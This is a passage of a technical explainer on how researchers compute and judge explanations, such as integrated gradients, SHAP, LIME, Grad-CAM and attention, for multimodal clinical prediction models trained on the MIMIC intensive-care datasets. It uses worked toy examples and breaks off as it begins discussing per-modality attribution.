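# Explaining medical AI predictions made from clinical notes, images and measurements in the MIMIC dataset

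## What does MIMIC contain, and how does a model combine its parts?

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a family of public datasets built from the records of one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology remove names and other identifiers from the records and release them to researchers, who use them to train predictive models. A typical model takes an intensive care patient's vital signs, notes and chest X-ray and returns a probability that the patient will die in hospital. The model gives no reasons for its prediction, so researchers compute explanations, such as a list of the words that raised the predicted risk or a patch of colour over the part of the X-ray that mattered most. Doctors may act on these explanations whether or not they show what the model used.

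An explanation of this kind can only point at something in the model's input, so the input comes first.

### Four datasets from one hospital

MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adult patients with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 stays in an intensive care unit (ICU), plus 7,870 newborns. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. Vital signs such as heart rate are recorded about once an hour, after a nurse has checked them. The text includes the progress notes that staff write while the patient is still in the unit (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*).

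MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 and is much larger, because it also includes the emergency department. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports 364,627 people, of whom 141,175 only visited the emergency department. The other 223,452 had 546,028 hospital admissions, and 65,366 of these people had a total of 94,458 ICU stays. These counts are for version 3.0; the current version, 3.1, fixed minor bugs. Many published models use version 2.2 or earlier. Version 2.2 has 73,181 ICU stays, so two papers that use MIMIC-IV may not cover the same patients.

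MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, but the MIMIC team generated new patient identifiers for MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) notes that patients therefore can't be matched between the two databases. A model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV may be tested on patients from its training set, and researchers would have no way to find out. To address this, the team released a separate subset of MIMIC-III containing only patients who are not in MIMIC-IV.

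MIMIC-IV keeps its text in a companion dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports for 237,427 patients. It has no other notes, such as nursing notes or daily progress notes. A discharge summary describes the whole admission in retrospect, including the final diagnoses, so a model that makes its prediction on the second day should not use it. Such a model can use only radiology reports and summaries of earlier admissions, and one of the reports may well be the radiologist's description of the same X-ray that the model receives as an image. When a MIMIC-IV paper reports that a model relied on "the notes", this could mean either type, so readers need to check which notes it used.

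The X-rays are in MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) reports 377,110 images in 227,835 studies, where a study is the set of images that share one written report. According to MIMIC's documentation site, the images come from 64,588 patients, and a study usually has a frontal and a side view. The team identified patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected every chest X-ray those patients had in the same years. Many of the images have text burned into the pixels, such as the patient's position. The team's software blacked out dates and identifying details but left the radiologically relevant text.

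All four datasets are available for free on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, to users who obtain credentials, complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement. In the agreement, which is the same for all four, users promise not to share the files or try to identify anyone, and to release the code behind any publication that uses the data. Researchers who add something to MIMIC, such as a radiologist's outlines of disease on the X-rays, should treat the result as sensitive too and share it on PhysioNet under the same terms.

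### How the records of one patient fit together

MIMIC-IV links records mainly through three identifiers. `subject_id` identifies the patient, `hadm_id` the hospital admission, and `stay_id` the ICU stay. The notes include `subject_id` and `hadm_id`, according to the MIMIC documentation. To link an X-ray to an admission, researchers first match the patient and then use the X-ray's date to find the right admission.

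The MIMIC team moved each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200 by a single random offset, which preserves the intervals between that patient's events. If a patient was admitted on 1 January 2105 and discharged on 3 January, and an X-ray with the same `subject_id` is dated 2 January, then the hospital took that X-ray during that admission. But two patients with dates in 2105 may have been in the hospital years apart. The team also altered ages over 89. MIMIC-IV lists them all as 91, while in MIMIC-III these patients appear to be more than 300 years old.

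In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a cough and fever on 1 March 2140. A technician takes a chest X-ray, a radiologist reports a white patch in the lower right lung that suggests pneumonia, and that evening she moves to intensive care. Over the next 48 hours, nurses chart her heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level. At hour 48, a model estimates the probability that she will die.

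### From records to a probability

Her data come in three modalities, or kinds of input: a table of measurements over time, text, and an image. A neural network cannot combine these directly, so each modality first passes through its own encoder, a part of the network that turns one kind of input into a fixed-length list of numbers (an embedding). *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, 2026) uses encoders that are fairly standard for work on MIMIC-IV, and the same encoders would work for the invented patient's data.

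- Her measurements become a table of 17 variables by hour, rescaled with statistics from the training patients. A transformer, a network that relates every step of a sequence to every other step, condenses the table into one embedding.
- Her notes go end to end in order of time. Software cuts them into overlapping chunks of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, encodes each chunk. The embedding of the notes is the average over chunks. In a record of ten chunks, one alarming paragraph thus counts for about a tenth.
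- Her X-ray shrinks to 224 by 224 pixels, a small fraction of its original detail. ResNet-34, a widely used image network, turns it into a coarse grid of features, and the encoder averages over the grid.

The last step in each encoder outputs an embedding of the same length, 256 numbers. The three embeddings are $z_L$ (measurements), $z_N$ (notes) and $z_I$ (image). The model combines them in a step called fusion, and where this step occurs affects how its predictions can be explained.

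In joint fusion the combination happens inside the network, before there is any prediction. The simplest version takes the average and applies one final layer:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{3}(z_L + z_N + z_I), \qquad s = w \cdot z + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are weights that the model learns in training, $s$ is a raw score, and $p$ is the probability of death. If the woman's score is −0.4, her probability is 0.40. Training adjusts the encoders and the final layer together, so each encoder adapts to what the other two provide. In this simple version the score is a sum, so an analyst could split it into a share for each modality. If the designer adds more layers after the average, or lets the embeddings modify one another before it, the score generally can't be split this way, because the effect of the X-ray then depends on the notes.

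In late fusion, a separate model for each modality produces a probability, and a simple rule combines the three. Suppose the measurements give 0.35, the notes 0.60 and the X-ray 0.25. The average is again 0.40, but now anyone can see that the notes raised it. However, because only the final probabilities are combined, the models cannot learn how a finding in one modality changes the meaning of a finding in another. For example, a hazy lung suggests infection in a patient with a fever, but it may be something else in a patient who has just received several litres of fluid.

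It is unclear how much accuracy a model loses in practice by leaving out interactions between types of data. Hooman and colleagues trained simple joint-fusion and late-fusion models on the same patients with the same encoders. For predicting death in the ICU, joint fusion had an AUROC (defined below) of 0.70 and late fusion 0.72, with reported spreads of 0.02 and 0.01. The difference is small and, if anything, favours late fusion, which leaves out the interactions. More elaborate designs did better. The best was their own model, which sends the evidence along separate, weighted routes and reached 0.80.

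Joint fusion is nonetheless the most common approach. *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 studies, most of them from 2023 or earlier. Of these, 39 used joint fusion (which the review calls intermediate fusion), nine used late fusion and another nine used early fusion. Early fusion puts the raw data into a single model without separate encoders, which is awkward for data as different as an X-ray and a table of blood tests. Most of the studies come from neurology and oncology, so the proportions are only a rough guide to intensive care. *MedPatch* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2025) combines joint and late fusion in one model for MIMIC data, with a component for patients who lack one of the modalities.

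### What the models predict, and how researchers score them

Death is the most common prediction target, either in the ICU or at any point in the hospital stay. The next most common is a set of 25 diagnosis groups, usually called phenotypes, such as pneumonia, heart failure and kidney failure. A patient may have several. The correct answers for this task come from billing codes that trained staff assign after reading the signed notes. Hooman and colleagues left discharge summaries out of the input because a summary often contains the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. Al Jorf and Shamout list discharge notes among their data, so the two papers' results on this task are hard to compare. An explanation that highlights "the notes" would also mean something different in each paper.

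In a third task, the model uses the X-ray alone to identify findings such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Software extracts the labels for these findings from the radiologists' reports. In the fourth, the model answers a question about an image in ordinary language, such as "Is there fluid on the left side?"

For the first three tasks the standard score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick at random one patient who died and one who survived; AUROC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died:

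$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{died}} > p_{\text{survived}})$$

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because only the order matters, a model could halve all its probabilities and keep the same AUROC, although the woman with pneumonia would now have a risk of 0.20 on her chart. The score can also look comfortable when the outcome is rare. The joint fusion baseline with an AUROC of 0.70 had an F1 of only 0.34, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deaths that the model catches. And neither number carries any information about which part of the input the model used.

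The fourth task usually calls for a different kind of system. The models so far are classifiers, which learn from MIMIC labels and produce a number for each item on a fixed list. A general medical vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. Its developers start from a large model trained on images and writing from many sources and adapt it to medicine, perhaps using some MIMIC data. Users can ask it about findings that aren't on a predefined list and ask for its reasons.

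Because of this difference, a result about heatmaps on a MIMIC classifier does not carry over to the written reasoning of a vision-language model, or vice versa, without a separate test. With a classifier, a researcher can change the input and measure how one number changes. A vision-language model produces its diagnosis and its written reasons by the same process, so the reasons are another output and may or may not describe how the model reached the diagnosis.

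### Which patients are left, and whose habits are in the data

The simplest way to train on three modalities is to keep only the patients who have all three. This leaves much less data. For their mortality task, Hooman and colleagues had 6,677 ICU stays with measurements, notes and an X-ray from the first 48 hours.

Linking the datasets also changes which patients are included. In their MIMIC-IV documentation, Johnson and colleagues warn that this can bias the sample, citing MIMIC-CXR, which is limited to emergency department patients and the years 2011–2016. The invented woman with pneumonia qualifies, but a man admitted for a planned heart operation does not if he never had a chest X-ray in the emergency department in those years, however many X-rays he has after surgery.

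Requiring an emergency X-ray probably removes mostly planned surgical patients, which would leave a group that is sicker on average. In MIMIC-III, the older database, 4.6% of admissions to the cardiac surgery recovery unit ended in death in hospital, compared with 14.5% for the medical ICU. The model would then learn what predicts death among the remaining patients, and its explanations would also be limited to that group. Methods that allow for missing modalities, such as MedPatch, avoid part of this problem, but they cannot supply X-rays that MIMIC-CXR never included.

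Hospital staff recorded these data to treat patients and send bills, and the MIMIC team deliberately left them uncleaned, so the data also reflect local practice. Johnson and colleagues show the chart of a patient after a cardiac arrest, with far more temperature readings at the start of the ICU stay than later, because staff were controlling the patient's temperature as a treatment. A model that receives the timing of readings could learn to associate frequent temperature readings with cardiac arrest, regardless of the temperatures recorded. The hospital also introduced barcode scanning for medicines ward by ward between 2014 and 2016, so a whole category of medication records appears partway through the dataset for reasons unrelated to the patients.

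Patterns like these can predict well in Boston but be useless in a hospital with different routines. Measuring AUROC on held-out MIMIC patients will not reveal them, because those patients were treated at the same hospital. This is one of the better reasons to want explanations.

### What it means for an explanation to be right

Most explanations of these models are attributions, which score each part of the input, such as the word "pneumonia" or the oxygen level at hour 30, by how much it contributed to the prediction. For an X-ray, the scores become a heatmap laid over the image. These explanations are also usually post hoc, meaning that they are computed after the model has been trained. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model's design, as with the weighted routes of Hooman and colleagues. Built-in weights have the advantage of taking part in the computation, but whether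 they describe it well still needs testing.

People judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how right it looks to a human reader. A doctor can judge plausibility from the X-ray and some medical knowledge, without examining the model, but judging faithfulness requires changing the model or its input and checking how the output responds.

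Localisation is a measure closely related to plausibility. An expert outlines the diseased region on the X-ray, and the researcher computes how far the heatmap overlaps with it. A common formula divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. If the outline contains 1,000 pixels, the heatmap covers 1,200, and 800 of those coincide, the score is 800/1,400, or 0.57. The formula compares these two regions without involving the model, so a high score means only that the heatmap highlights much the same area that the expert outlined.

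Suppose another model, trained on X-rays alone, gives the woman with pneumonia a 0.60 probability of death. Its heatmap highlights the white patch in her lower right lung, so the radiologist is satisfied and the localisation score is high. A researcher then blanks out the patch and reruns the model, and the probability only drops to 0.58. She restores the patch and covers a small text marker in the corner, which records that the patient was lying in bed for the X-ray. The probability falls to 0.25. Patients too ill to stand have their X-rays taken lying down, and the model has learned to rely on the marker.

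The numbers are invented, and a real test would need more care, because the training images contained no blanked-out rectangles. But the heatmap in this example is plausible and unfaithful. A doctor who trusted it would believe that the model had used the pneumonia, and would not know that the model might give a low risk to an equally sick patient whose X-ray lacked the marker. A heatmap centred on the marker would have described this model correctly, but it would have scored zero for localisation, and the radiologist would probably have dismissed it as a malfunction.

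## How is a prediction traced to particular words, pixels and measurements?

Researchers can compute an attribution in several ways, and two methods may rank the inputs differently for the same model and patient. This usually happens because the methods define "contribution" differently, not because of a calculation error. A two-word note can illustrate the difference.

Suppose a radiology report contains only the words "no effusion", meaning no fluid around the lung, and a model turns it into a raw risk score:

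$$s = 0.6e - 0.5ne$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the word "effusion" is present and 0 if it is absent, and $n$ does the same for "no". The numbers are invented. "Effusion" alone scores 0.6. "No" alone scores 0, because it has nothing to negate. Together they score 0.1, and the task is to work out how much of that comes from each word.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same.

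$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e} = 0.6 - 0.5n = 0.1, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial n} = -0.5e = -0.5$$

With "no" in place, a slightly stronger "effusion" would hardly raise the score, whereas a slightly stronger "no" would lower it quickly. The two slopes add up to −0.4, which is not the score, and there is no reason why it should be. (In a real network each word is an embedding of several hundred numbers. Each number has its own slope, and the analyst has to combine them into one value per word.)

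Gradients can understate the evidence for a prediction when the classifier is very confident. The last step of most classifiers converts a raw score into a probability along a curve that is nearly flat at both ends. At a raw score of 6, the probability is 0.998 and the slope is only about 0.0025. If a patient has overwhelming signs of illness, the gradient for every one of those signs can therefore be near zero.

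*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoid this problem. The analyst picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$. The attribution of input $i$ is its average slope along the way, multiplied by how far that input moved:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

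For the two-word report, the baseline is an empty report. $e$ and $n$ rise together from 0 to 1, so both equal $\alpha$ at any point on the path. The slope for "effusion" is $0.6 - 0.5\alpha$, which averages 0.35. The slope for "no" is $-0.5\alpha$, which averages −0.25. The two averages add up to the score, 0.1.

Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning. An attribution of 0.35 contributes 0.35 to the difference between the two outputs.

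"Effusion" gets 0.1 from the gradient and 0.35 from integrated gradients, and both are right. The gradient measures how the score would change if this report changed slightly, while integrated gradients divide the difference in score between an empty report and this one among the words. The word "no" does affect the score. Its joint effect with "effusion" is −0.5, and integrated gradients give half of that to each word, which leaves "effusion" with 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. A doctor who sees "effusion +0.35" on a screen could easily think that the model hadn't taken "no" into account.

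The equal split is a convention that comes from choosing the straight line. A path that adds "effusion" first and "no" second gives 0.6 to "effusion" and −0.5 to "no", and the opposite order gives them 0.1 and 0. Each pair sums to 0.1. Mathematicians have given good arguments for the straight line by showing that several different sets of reasonable requirements lead to it, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

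In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) used 20 points for vital signs and 25 for notes in a MIMIC-III model. For the two-word report, 20 points at 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1 give 0.3375 and −0.2625, which sum to 0.075, a quarter less than the true total. Using the midpoint of each interval would have given exact values here. Analysts can catch such errors with almost no extra computation by comparing the sum with the actual difference in output.

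### Removing parts of the input

A more direct approach is to take something away and run the model again. This is occlusion, a simple form of ablation:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Removing "effusion" lowers the score from 0.1 to 0, so the word's contribution is 0.1. The score rises to 0.6 without "no", which therefore has a contribution of −0.5. These values match the gradients only because this formula is linear in each word when the other stays fixed. On an X-ray, the analyst covers one square at a time and colours each square by how much the output changed.

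Occlusion fails when the record contains the same finding more than once. Suppose both the radiology report and a nursing note mention an effusion, and the model adds 0.6 to its score if it finds at least one mention. Removing only one mention leaves the score unchanged, so each gets an attribution of zero, although together they add 0.6.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many random combinations of parts and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results and reports the coefficients:

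$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$L$ is the squared error of $g$ as an imitation of the real model $f$. $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes using too many parts. The two-word report has only four possible copies. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives 0.35 and −0.25, the same as integrated gradients. If each missing word divides a copy's weight by four, the answer becomes 0.2 and −0.4. As the weighting favors the original even more, the answer approaches the gradients, 0.1 and −0.5. So a setting that the doctor never sees can move the result from one end of the range to the other. In *SHAMSUL*, Alam, Hollmén and colleagues (2023) ran LIME with its standard settings on a network for CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays from Stanford.

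Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who worked together. The parts of the input join one at a time, each part receives the change it causes when it joins, and the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ parts, and $S$ is the set of parts that have already joined. Two words can join in two orders. If "effusion" joins first, it gets 0.6 and "no" gets −0.5. If "no" joins first, it gets 0 and "effusion" gets 0.1. The averages are 0.35 for "effusion" and −0.25 for "no", again equal to integrated gradients, although the two methods generally differ in a real network. The Shapley values for the repeated "effusion" are also sensible, with each mention getting 0.3.

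The number of subsets doubles with every added part, so most people estimate Shapley values with SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations) software. One version, KernelSHAP, works much like LIME but weights the altered copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Treating each modality as a single part makes the calculation far smaller.

### What counts as absent?

All of these methods except the plain gradient need a replacement for the missing input. A heart rate could be replaced with any of several values. Suppose each extra beat per minute adds 0.002 to a model's score, and a patient's heart rate is 110.

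| Baseline heart rate | What it represents | Attribution for a rate of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A blank input | 0.220 |
| 86 | A typical healthy value | 0.048 |
| 90 | The average patient in the training data (invented) | 0.040 |
| 120 | The same patient yesterday | −0.020 |

Every row uses the same model and satisfies completeness, yet her heart rate looks like the main reason for alarm in the top row and a mild reassurance in the bottom one. A heart rate of zero makes little sense to a doctor as a neutral starting point, since it means the patient has no heartbeat, but a programmer could easily choose it by default.

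Missing laboratory tests are harder to handle. An absent lactate result could be read as zero, as normal, or as a sign that nobody ordered the test. The last is informative because doctors tend to order lactate when they are worried. Bakumenko and colleagues give the model both a value and a flag that records whether staff measured it. Their software fills each gap with the last known value or, if there is none, a fixed normal one (86 for heart rate, 118 for systolic blood pressure). An analyst can then examine separately how the value and the fact of measurement affected the prediction.

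Their baseline for integrated gradients is a table of zeros, meant to represent the absence of measurements. This suits their network, which skips any hour whose entries are all zero, but a gap in a real patient's record is encoded differently, as a filled-in value and a flag. The software also rescales the numbers, so if the hour weren't skipped, a zero for heart rate would mean the training average.

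The skipping may cause another problem. One small step away from the baseline, the entries are no longer exactly zero, so the network switches from skipping all 48 hours to reading them. The output can jump at that point, and a method that only adds up slopes will miss the jump. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that completeness holds if the function is differentiable everywhere.

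For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. Bakumenko and colleagues use the embedding of the padding token, a filler that makes short notes as long as the others. Deleting a word can be misleading, because removing "no" from "no effusion" leaves a report of an effusion, not a neutral report. If we do use the report "effusion" as the baseline, integrated gradients give −0.5 to "no" and zero to "effusion". That is probably the best explanation if the doctor wants to know how the negation affected the prediction.

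For images, the same 2017 paper suggests an all-black baseline. The formula multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a pixel that is already black gets zero however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung appears as a dark region of air where there should be lung tissue. A black baseline therefore gives the least credit to the area that shows the collapse. Some analysts instead use a grey image or a blurred copy of the X-ray. Another option is to average over many baselines, such as real X-rays from other patients. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the attributions then sum to the prediction minus the average prediction for those baselines. The result is a comparison with a typical patient, which doctors also make.

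### Grad-CAM and attention

Two popular methods avoid the baseline by using numbers from inside the network.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is for image networks. After many layers, such a network has reduced the X-ray to a coarse grid with several hundred feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score $y^c$ for a finding $c$ at every cell of a map $A^k$, and averages over the map's $Z$ cells to get a weight. It then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU function):

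$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are just two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they have values of 2 and 1 gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and shows up brightly. A cell with values of 0.5 and 3 gets 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. A standard Grad-CAM heatmap therefore leaves out evidence against the finding. If a sharp, clear corner at the base of the lung lowered the model's score for fluid, that corner stays blank.

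The heatmap's smooth blobs of colour also make it look more detailed than it is. ResNet-34, the image network from the earlier example, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid. Software stretches the heatmap's 49 values over the X-ray, so each one covers 32 by 32 pixels, an area that can easily contain a small nodule. If the model fuses its modalities in a way that lets them interact, changing the notes can also change the heatmap for the same X-ray, because the gradient passes through the fusion step.

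Attention weights come from transformers. To update the embedding of one token, a transformer takes a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from tokens $i$ and $j$. The weights for each token sum to 1, so it is tempting to colour the words by them. The trouble is that a transformer has many layers, and after one layer the position of "effusion" already holds information from "no".

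Attention rollout tries to follow this mixing. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, since every token also keeps its own content, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + I)$$

Suppose that in layer 1 "effusion" puts 0.6 of its attention on "no" and 0.4 on itself, while every other token attends only to itself. In layer 2, a summary token, from which the model makes its prediction, puts 0.9 of its attention on "effusion" and 0.1 on "no". Judged by the last layer alone, "no" looks unimportant because it gets only a tenth of the weight. Rollout gives "no" 0.185 and "effusion" 0.315, so "no" gets 37% of the weight on the two words.

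That is an improvement, but both numbers are positive, so neither shows that "no" pushed the score down. Attention measures how much of a token goes into the mix, but later layers may not use it. *What are you looking at?*, a paper on medical models that combine modalities, cites a finding that attention-based methods cannot adequately measure the importance of single features, and recommends treating the model as a black box instead.

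MIMIC researchers use attention anyway, no doubt partly because their models already compute the weights. *Multimodal temporal-clinical note network for mortality prediction* shows its MIMIC-III model attending to words about medical procedures and takes this as a sign of better interpretability. *Visual prompt engineering for multimodal and irregularly sampled medical data* overlays a MIMIC model's attention weights on images and text. Both papers give evidence about whether the explanations are plausible, but not about whether they are faithful to how the model made its prediction.

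### What each method suits, and what it costs

The costs below are for explaining one prediction. A forward pass is one run of the model, and a backward pass computes the gradients.

| Method | Best suited to | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any neural network, as a quick look | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Notes and time series | One forward and one backward pass per point on the path |
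| Grad-CAM | X-rays, in networks that keep a grid of features | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| Attention, rollout | Transformers for text, image patches or hours | One forward pass, plus a matrix product per layer for rollout |
| Occlusion | X-ray regions, sentences, blocks of hours | One forward pass per part: 196 for an X-ray in 16-pixel squares |
| LIME | Inputs that divide into a few dozen parts | 1,000 altered copies in Alam and colleagues |
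| Shapley values | Tables with few variables | $2^M$ forward passes if exact; 1,000 samples in Alam and colleagues |

An exact Shapley calculation for 17 vital signs and similar variables takes 131,072 runs, which is feasible with a small model. But if each variable has a separate value for each of 48 hours, the calculation has 816 parts and no computer could finish it. Bakumenko and colleagues avoid SHAP because it takes so much computation on long sequences. Their notes are up to 8,192 tokens long, and 25 passes over a note that long are manageable. Sampling makes SHAP and LIME practical, but a different random sample can produce a somewhat different explanation for the same patient.

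Grouping the hours or the words also reduces the computation needed, and it changes the scores. If "no effusion" counts as one part, it gets a score of 0.1 and the puzzle about the two words no longer arises. Bakumenko and colleagues do something similar when they display results, merging "no" or "denies" with the word that follows, as in "no insulin". This seems clearly better for doctors than showing two separate words with opposite signs.

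### Why a word, a pixel and a heart rate don't share a scale

A hospital might want a single list of the top ten reasons for a prediction, drawn from notes, images and measurements. Plain gradients can't give a meaningful list because their units differ. The slope for heart rate is per beat per minute, the slope for a pixel is per shade of grey, and the slope for a word is with respect to an embedding, which has no units. Rescaling an input can also change the ranking. For example, the slope of 0.002 per beat becomes 0.036 if the model receives heart rate in steps of 18 beats.

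Integrated gradients multiply each slope by the distance the input moves from its baseline, so every attribution is in units of the model's output, whatever units the input was measured in. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes how the attributions stay the same if we stretch or shift the inputs and baseline and adjust the model to match.

The baselines still differ, though. If the baseline is a normal heart rate for vital signs and an empty page for notes, a patient's normal heart rate receives zero credit, while every routine word in her notes can receive some. The notes look more important partly because the analyst compared them with an empty page rather than with a routine note.

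The number of parts in each input also affects which ones rank highest. If a 224 by 224 X-ray contributes 0.10 and the credit is spread evenly over its 50,176 pixels, each pixel gets about 0.000002. If the notes also contribute 0.10, spread evenly over ten words, each word gets 0.01. The top-ten list will contain only those words, although the X-ray contributed just as much.

Late fusion also makes predictions harder to trace. In the model of Bakumenko and colleagues, one network processes the vital signs, another processes the notes, and a logistic regression combines their outputs into the probability the doctor sees. The integrated gradients for a word explain only the probability from the notes network. With logistic regression, the same change in that probability can change the final one by different amounts for different patients. If the final step were a plain average of three models,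 a word that added 0.09 to the notes probability would always add 0.03 to the final one. It is safer to show a separate list for each modality, as Bakumenko and colleagues do.

Displays often drop completeness as well. Bakumenko and colleagues show only words whose attribution is at least 20% of the largest one with the same sign, and for a repeated word they show its highest value. "Poor prognosis" and "opacification" are shown as raising the risk, and "transfer to step-down" (a less intensive ward) as lowering it. Short lists like these are readable, but their numbers no longer add up to a meaningful total, so a doctor can't tell how much of the prediction they leave out.

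### What published models use

Farhadizadeh and colleagues reviewed 69 multimodal studies, 14 of which addressed interpretability. Four of the 14 used SHAP, two used Grad-CAM or similar gradient methods, and two used integrated gradients or attention. The other six built interpretable networks or ranked features by other means. The review only included studies that tackled a modelling problem, so it misses papers that add a heatmap without comment. Only 23 of the 69 studies published their code, which makes baselines harder to check.

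Researchers often use a different explanation method for each modality. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review of pneumonia models, describes SHAP for tables of clinical variables and one multimodal model that uses Grad-CAM for images and attention for the other inputs. Sometimes a modality is not explained. *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* combines admission notes with 52 clinical variables, but its SHAP ranking covers only the variables, with consciousness, urine output and mechanical ventilation among the top 20. A doctor reading the ranking could mistake these for the main influences on the prediction, when the strongest may have been in a note.

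*Explainable multimodal deep learning models for variable-length sequences in critically ill patients* (Martin, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) applies a single method to both measurements and notes. Its recurrent networks process a patient's stay, of any length, one hour at a time and carry a memory forward. Each hour's input includes both measurements and notes, which one version of the model combines before the recurrent layers and the other combines after them. The models predict death within 24 hours, discharge within seven days, and the start of a ventilator or of drugs that raise blood pressure within four hours. The abstract describes the data only as "a publicly available EHR dataset" (electronic health records), which is consistent with MIMIC but doesn't confirm it.

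The combined models beat those with a single modality on every task. Their advantage in AUPRC was under 0.01 for the four-hour predictions and larger for the longer ones. AUPRC is the area under a curve that shows what share of alarms are correct as the model catches more cases. Integrated gradients gave each input an attribution for each hour, and the prominent inputs included oxygen saturation and the words "weaning" and "extubation", which both refer to taking a patient off a ventilator. These words are sensible predictors, but they describe what the staff were planning, so the model's predictions may partly reflect the doctors' own forecast.

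*Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025), an earlier study also co-written by Matthew Churpek, combined hourly attributions into one ranking. It used data from ward patients in Chicago and Wisconsin, not MIMIC. Software turned the notes into codes for medical concepts, and the team added up each concept's integrated gradients over all embedding dimensions and hours in a sample of 5,000 admissions. They then multiplied each total by a factor that favours rare concepts, giving a concept found in 5 admissions about ten times the weight of one found in 2,500.

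The top concepts included "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy and dialysis. These look reasonable, but the ranking depends on the rarity factor as well as the model, and positive and negative attributions for the same concept can cancel when summed. The team also computed the ranking for the weakest of their six models, which had an AUPRC of 0.158, compared with 0.199 for the model without notes and 0.208 for the best model with notes. The published list therefore doesn't describe the model that a hospital would choose.

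## How much did the notes, the images and the measurements each contribute?

A doctor who sees a high predicted risk may first want to know whether it came from the notes, the X-ray or the bedside measurements. This is easier to study than the influence of single words and pixels, because three modalities can be present or absent in only eight combinations and an analyst can run the model on all of them. Working out each modality's contribution from those outputs is harder.

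### Removing a modality or sharing the credit

The simplest method is leave-one-out ablation, which applies occlusion to a whole modality. The alternative is to compute Shapley values by adding whole modalities one at a time, rather than words or pixels.

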